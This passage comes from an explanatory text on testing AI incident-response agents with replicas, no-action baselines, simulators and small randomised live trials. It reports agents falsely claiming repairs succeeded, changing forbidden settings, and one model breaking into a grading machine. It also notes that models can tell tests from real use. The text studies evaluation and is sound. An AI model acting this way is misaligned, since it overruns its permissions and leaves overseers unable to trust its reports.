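A parity check suits a rewrite, which shouldn't change anything visible, but copied traffic can also help to judge a proposal that is meant to change something, such as a rollback to end an incident. In the checkout incident, the company could send copies of payment requests to the old version, with the card charges blocked. If the old version can't read the current data, it will fail within seconds, and the reviewer will know that the rollback would have made things worse. If it works, the reviewer can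 rule out that problem but still won't know whether a rollback would have ended the errors for good.

### Replicas with planted faults

A replica lets the agent carry out its whole proposal. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) includes 20 incidents in working copies of three applications: an online shop, a business-management system and a workplace chat service. Each run starts a fresh copy, plants one or more faults and keeps simulated users active. The agent has an hour to find and repair the problem.

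After the agent stops, software monitors the service for three minutes under continuing traffic. It then restarts the affected part or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair lasts. It also checks that the agent changed only what the task allowed and damaged no protected data. For each task, the researchers confirmed that a scripted reference fix passes these checks and that doing nothing fails them.

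Across 3,000 runs with ten models, 38% passed. The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest reasoning setting, passed about 65%. The table shows how much the verdict depends on what the evaluator checks:

| | Repair lasted and stayed within the rules | Repair did not last or broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Service recovered | 1,139 | 990 |
| Service did not recover | 246 | 625 |

An evaluator who checked only whether the service had recovered would have passed 71% of the runs, and nearly half of those passes would have been mistakes.

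Many of the failures would have been hard to see in a written proposal. In 782 failed runs, the repair was in place when the agent finished but did not survive a restart or the next trigger. In 756, the agent announced success while the service was still too slow or returning too many errors. In 448, it changed a setting it was not permitted to touch. A run can belong to more than one group. The counts are approximate because the study reports 1,948 failures, but its pass rate implies 1,861. A careful reader with a list of permitted settings could have caught the forbidden changes but would have been unlikely to catch the other failures.

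The study also provides enough data to estimate how well a reviewer would do with a perfect answer key. Agents took every action in the reference fix in 1,638 runs, of which 966 passed. They took only some of those actions, or none, in another 1,329 runs, of which 73 passed. A reviewer who approved exactly the runs that contained the whole reference fix would have approved 93% of the successful runs (966 of 1,039), but also 35% of the failed ones (672 of 1,928). In the earlier notation, s is 0.93 and f is 0.35.

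Of those 672 failures, 340 occurred only because the service had not recovered. Sometimes a queue of delayed work was still draining when the agent stopped. More often the fault had left damage, such as duplicated records, that the agent never cleared up. In most of the other failures, the agent broke a safety check, for example by correcting a limit and later raising it too far. A reviewer who saw the complete list of actions might have noticed some of these later mistakes, so 0.35 is probably a little high for a careful person. The 0.93 may be too high for ordinary incidents, because the tasks allowed so few changes that a good fix could rarely differ from the reference.

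Even in a replica, a brief check can make a failed repair look successful. Fu and colleagues modified one task so that a hidden process restored the fault about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had solved the problem, each time after a test that happened to succeed before the fault returned. A longer check rejected all 11 reports.

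### A second run in which nobody acts

A company can also reset a replica. It can plant the checkout fault three times and try a rollback, a restart and waiting once each, which gives it a version of all three potential outcomes. It can then repeat the runs to see how much the results vary by chance.

Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*, made such a comparison part of a benchmark. An agent operates a replica while about 60 faults appear over an hour, often several at once, and it gets a chance to act every two minutes. Most faults come and go within four to twelve minutes. The researchers also record a run with the same schedule of faults and no agent. They count requests that fail or take more than 2.5 seconds, and calculate

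degradation level = degraded requests with the agent / degraded requests with no action

If 240 requests are affected when nobody acts and 120 are affected when the agent acts, the level is 50%. If 300 are affected when the agent acts, the level is 125%, and the users would have been better off without the agent.

The run without an agent matters because these faults end by themselves. Without that run, an agent that restarted a server just before a fault ended would seem to have fixed it, as the engineer did in the story where a passing network fault caused the checkout errors.

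The benchmark tested ten methods, nine of them with two language models each. The levels ranged from 77.4% to 150.5%, and seven of the 19 combinations scored above 100%. But the measure is noisy. One agent, ORBIT, took no actions, so its level should have been 100%, but it was 92.8% with one model and 98.6% with the other. Another, OpsMem, scored 124.3% with one model after only five actions in three runs. Either those few actions did a lot of harm or chance accounts for much of the difference. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one no-action recording for each release of the benchmark. Several recordings would show how much runs can differ when no agent acts.

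An agent earns points on the main score for grouping the alerts from a fault, finding its cause and repairing it. The best method scored 41.3 out of 100, nearly all of it for grouping alerts and finding causes. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. Both models were inexpensive, and stronger models might do better.

Timing caused some of the failures. In one run, Claude Code identified the affected service but tried two useless configuration changes before it rolled the service back. The rollback was the right remedy, but it came two minutes before the fault ended, too late to take effect. A reviewer who read the proposal without knowing when it was made would probably have approved it.

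### Simulators

Some situations can't be recreated, such as the exact traffic on a street, so carmakers simulate them. When Waymo tested its cars, a trained driver sat at the wheel and took over on sensing danger, so the car never carried out what it had been about to do. Waymo then simulated what would have happened if the driver had not stepped in. Its 2020 report on 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix listed 47 collisions and minor contacts, of which 18 were real and 29 happened only in simulation.

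More than half of that safety record therefore depended on the simulator, which had to predict how other people would have reacted to something the car never did. If simulated drivers brake sooner than real ones, the simulator will miss some collisions. Waymo now runs cars with nobody at the wheel and can count their real crashes. It still uses simulation to test new software before release, when there are no real crashes to count.

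Engineers usually write a simulator's rules by hand or measure them, but software can also learn them from logs. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* describes a simulator for language-model agents that is learned only from records of other agents. The tested agent chooses an action, the simulator generates what the agent would see next, and the agent chooses again. Another part of the simulator predicts the reward at each step. The agent's estimated score is its average total reward over many simulated runs.

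The researchers tried this on four kinds of task, including shopping on an imitation website and doing household chores in a text-based game. They also ran the agents for real and compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Across six set-ups, the simulator's correlation ranged from 0.67 to 0.90 and averaged 0.82. Self-normalised weighting, the best of the older methods tested, averaged 0.48.

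These results are encouraging but not very precise. Five of the six set-ups compared only five versions of an agent, and in one of them the 95% interval ran from −0.91 to 1.00. The versions also differed in a simple way, by acting at random 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. A company usually wants to compare two competent agents, which is harder.

The simulated scores may also be misleading, because the simulator shifts its responses towards futures that fit the tested agent's likely choices. A real server responds to a command in the same way whichever agent sends it, but two agents in this simulator face slightly different worlds. This shift seems to help with ranking, since the correlation on the shopping task fell from 0.90 to 0.30 without it, but the study does not test whether the scores are right in absolute terms.

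Running a simulator more times doesn't correct its errors. Suppose that restarts really end 72% of a certain kind of incident and rollbacks end 70%, but the simulator gives rollbacks an 80% success rate because it leaves out problems with old data. After a million simulated incidents, the company would have a very precise estimate of 80% and would wrongly choose rollbacks. If the simulator overstated both success rates by 10 points, the company would still choose correctly, although it would expect too many successes. A simulator may therefore be good enough to rank agents but not to decide whether the best one is safe to use.

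Errors also build up over several steps. If a simulator has an independent 95% chance of getting each response right, it has about a 60% chance of getting ten in a row right.

A simulator that learns from an incident log also has the same gaps and hidden biases as the log. One remedy the researchers suggest as an extension is to rank agents in the simulator, then use a small number of real runs to test the best agents and those that are hardest to tell apart.

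### Carrying out a small random share

A company can also carry out some of the agent's proposals for real. Suppose the online shop's agent makes 2,000 proposals a year that are low-risk and easy to undo, such as taking one faulty server out of service. Software carries out a random 5% of them, and the engineers handle the other cases as before.

This creates the overlap that logs often lack, because every eligible proposal has at least a 5% chance of being carried out. The company can expect about 100 real results a year. If 90 of the 100 work, the estimated success rate for all 2,000 proposals is 90%, give or take about six percentage points. The estimate needs no weighting because every proposal had the same chance.

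If the engineers succeeded in 85% of the remaining 1,900 cases, the agent seems to be five points better, but the 95% interval runs from about one point worse to 11 points better. The company would need a larger share or a longer trial to be sure. The result also applies only to eligible proposals, and the dangerous ones were deliberately left out.

Google has shown that randomised comparisons are possible during real incidents, at least for advice. It tested a tool that suggests a likely cause to the on-call engineer, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that it reduced the average time to mitigation by 10%. They don't say how many incidents the test covered. Google also has an emergency control for agents that act, which lets engineers pause everything in progress and block new actions. Any live trial should have such a control.

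Small trials are much worse at detecting rare disasters. If an action does serious harm once in 1,000 times, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent trials is

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ

The table gives this chance and the highest harm rate consistent, at 95% confidence, with observing no harm. That rate is roughly 3 / n.

| Trials, all without harm | Chance of such a record if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 | 95% upper bound on the rate |
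|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 1 in 34 |
| 500 | 61% | 1 in 167 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1 in 334 |
| 3,000 | 5% | 1 in 1,000 |

At 100 trials a year, the shop would need 30 years to reach the 3,000 trials in the last row. If one of those trials caused harm, the upper bound would rise to about 1 in 630. Showing that the agent is more dangerous than the engineers would take even longer. For the company to have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 2 in 1,000 from 1 in 1,000, the agent and the engineers would each have to handle about 23,500 cases.

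The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the actions the agent will take later. Three thousand harmless restarts of web servers are little evidence that restarting a database is safe, and one version's record may not apply to the next version of the agent. For rare disasters, a company therefore has to rely mostly on restricting what the agent can do and on deliberately creating the dangerous conditions in a replica.

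### How different a replica is from production

The usual objection to replicas is that they have less data and fewer users than the real system, and no other teams making changes at the same time. Nobody appears to have measured the effect of these differences directly, by giving an agent the same incidents in a replica and in production. But there is evidence that details of the set-up can change results a lot. Datadog's agent did worse once its test incidents included unrelated signals. In SRE-Marathon, an agent repaired half the faults in short runs, which had five faults that stayed until the end, but 0.6% in the full runs, which had about 60 short-lived ones. The short runs differed in other ways too, so the number of faults may not explain the whole drop. On a single application, the same agent scored between 7.3 and 20.1 depending on which faults the schedule included.

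The agent may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Fu and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was fairly good at telling tests from real use, and they wrote their instructions to avoid hinting that the tasks were a test. In an early version of the tasks, which left out required submission criteria, Claude Opus 5 broke into the grading machine instead of completing the task. An agent's behaviour in a badly built replica may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour at work, though a company would probably want to know about a break-in wherever it happened.

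A company can measure part of the gap between its replica and production by replaying actions that its engineers took. Suppose they restarted the servers in 50 past incidents, and 40 of those recovered. The company recreates all 50 in its replica and restarts the servers again. Suppose the replica recovers in 38 of the 40 successful cases but also in six of the 10 failures. A rollback that works in this replica would then be only slightly more likely to work in production than the company already thought, because the replica often recovers when production didn't. A rollback that fails there would be stronger evidence, as long as the failure isn't due to something missing from the replica.

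For some proposals, a live test is easier to run and more convincing than a replica. The action must be easy to undo, its harm must show quickly, and it must be possible to limit the test to a few users. In the checkout incident, the engineer could have rolled back one server out of 50 and restarted another. Both would have faced the same payments at the same moment, which is about as close as anyone can get to seeing two potential outcomes of one incident. If the shop handles 1,000 payments a minute, each server handles about 20. If the old version failed completely and the engineer needed five minutes to notice and undo the rollback, about 100 payments would fail, a small number if the whole shop is losing hundreds a minute.

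The live test would be a mistake if the old version could write damaged records to a database that all 50 servers share, because switching the server back would not repair them. The company should therefore try the undo step in a replica first, then check the data as well as the settings. A proposal that would delete data, move money or send messages to customers should be run only in the replica until someone is ready to approve it as a real action.
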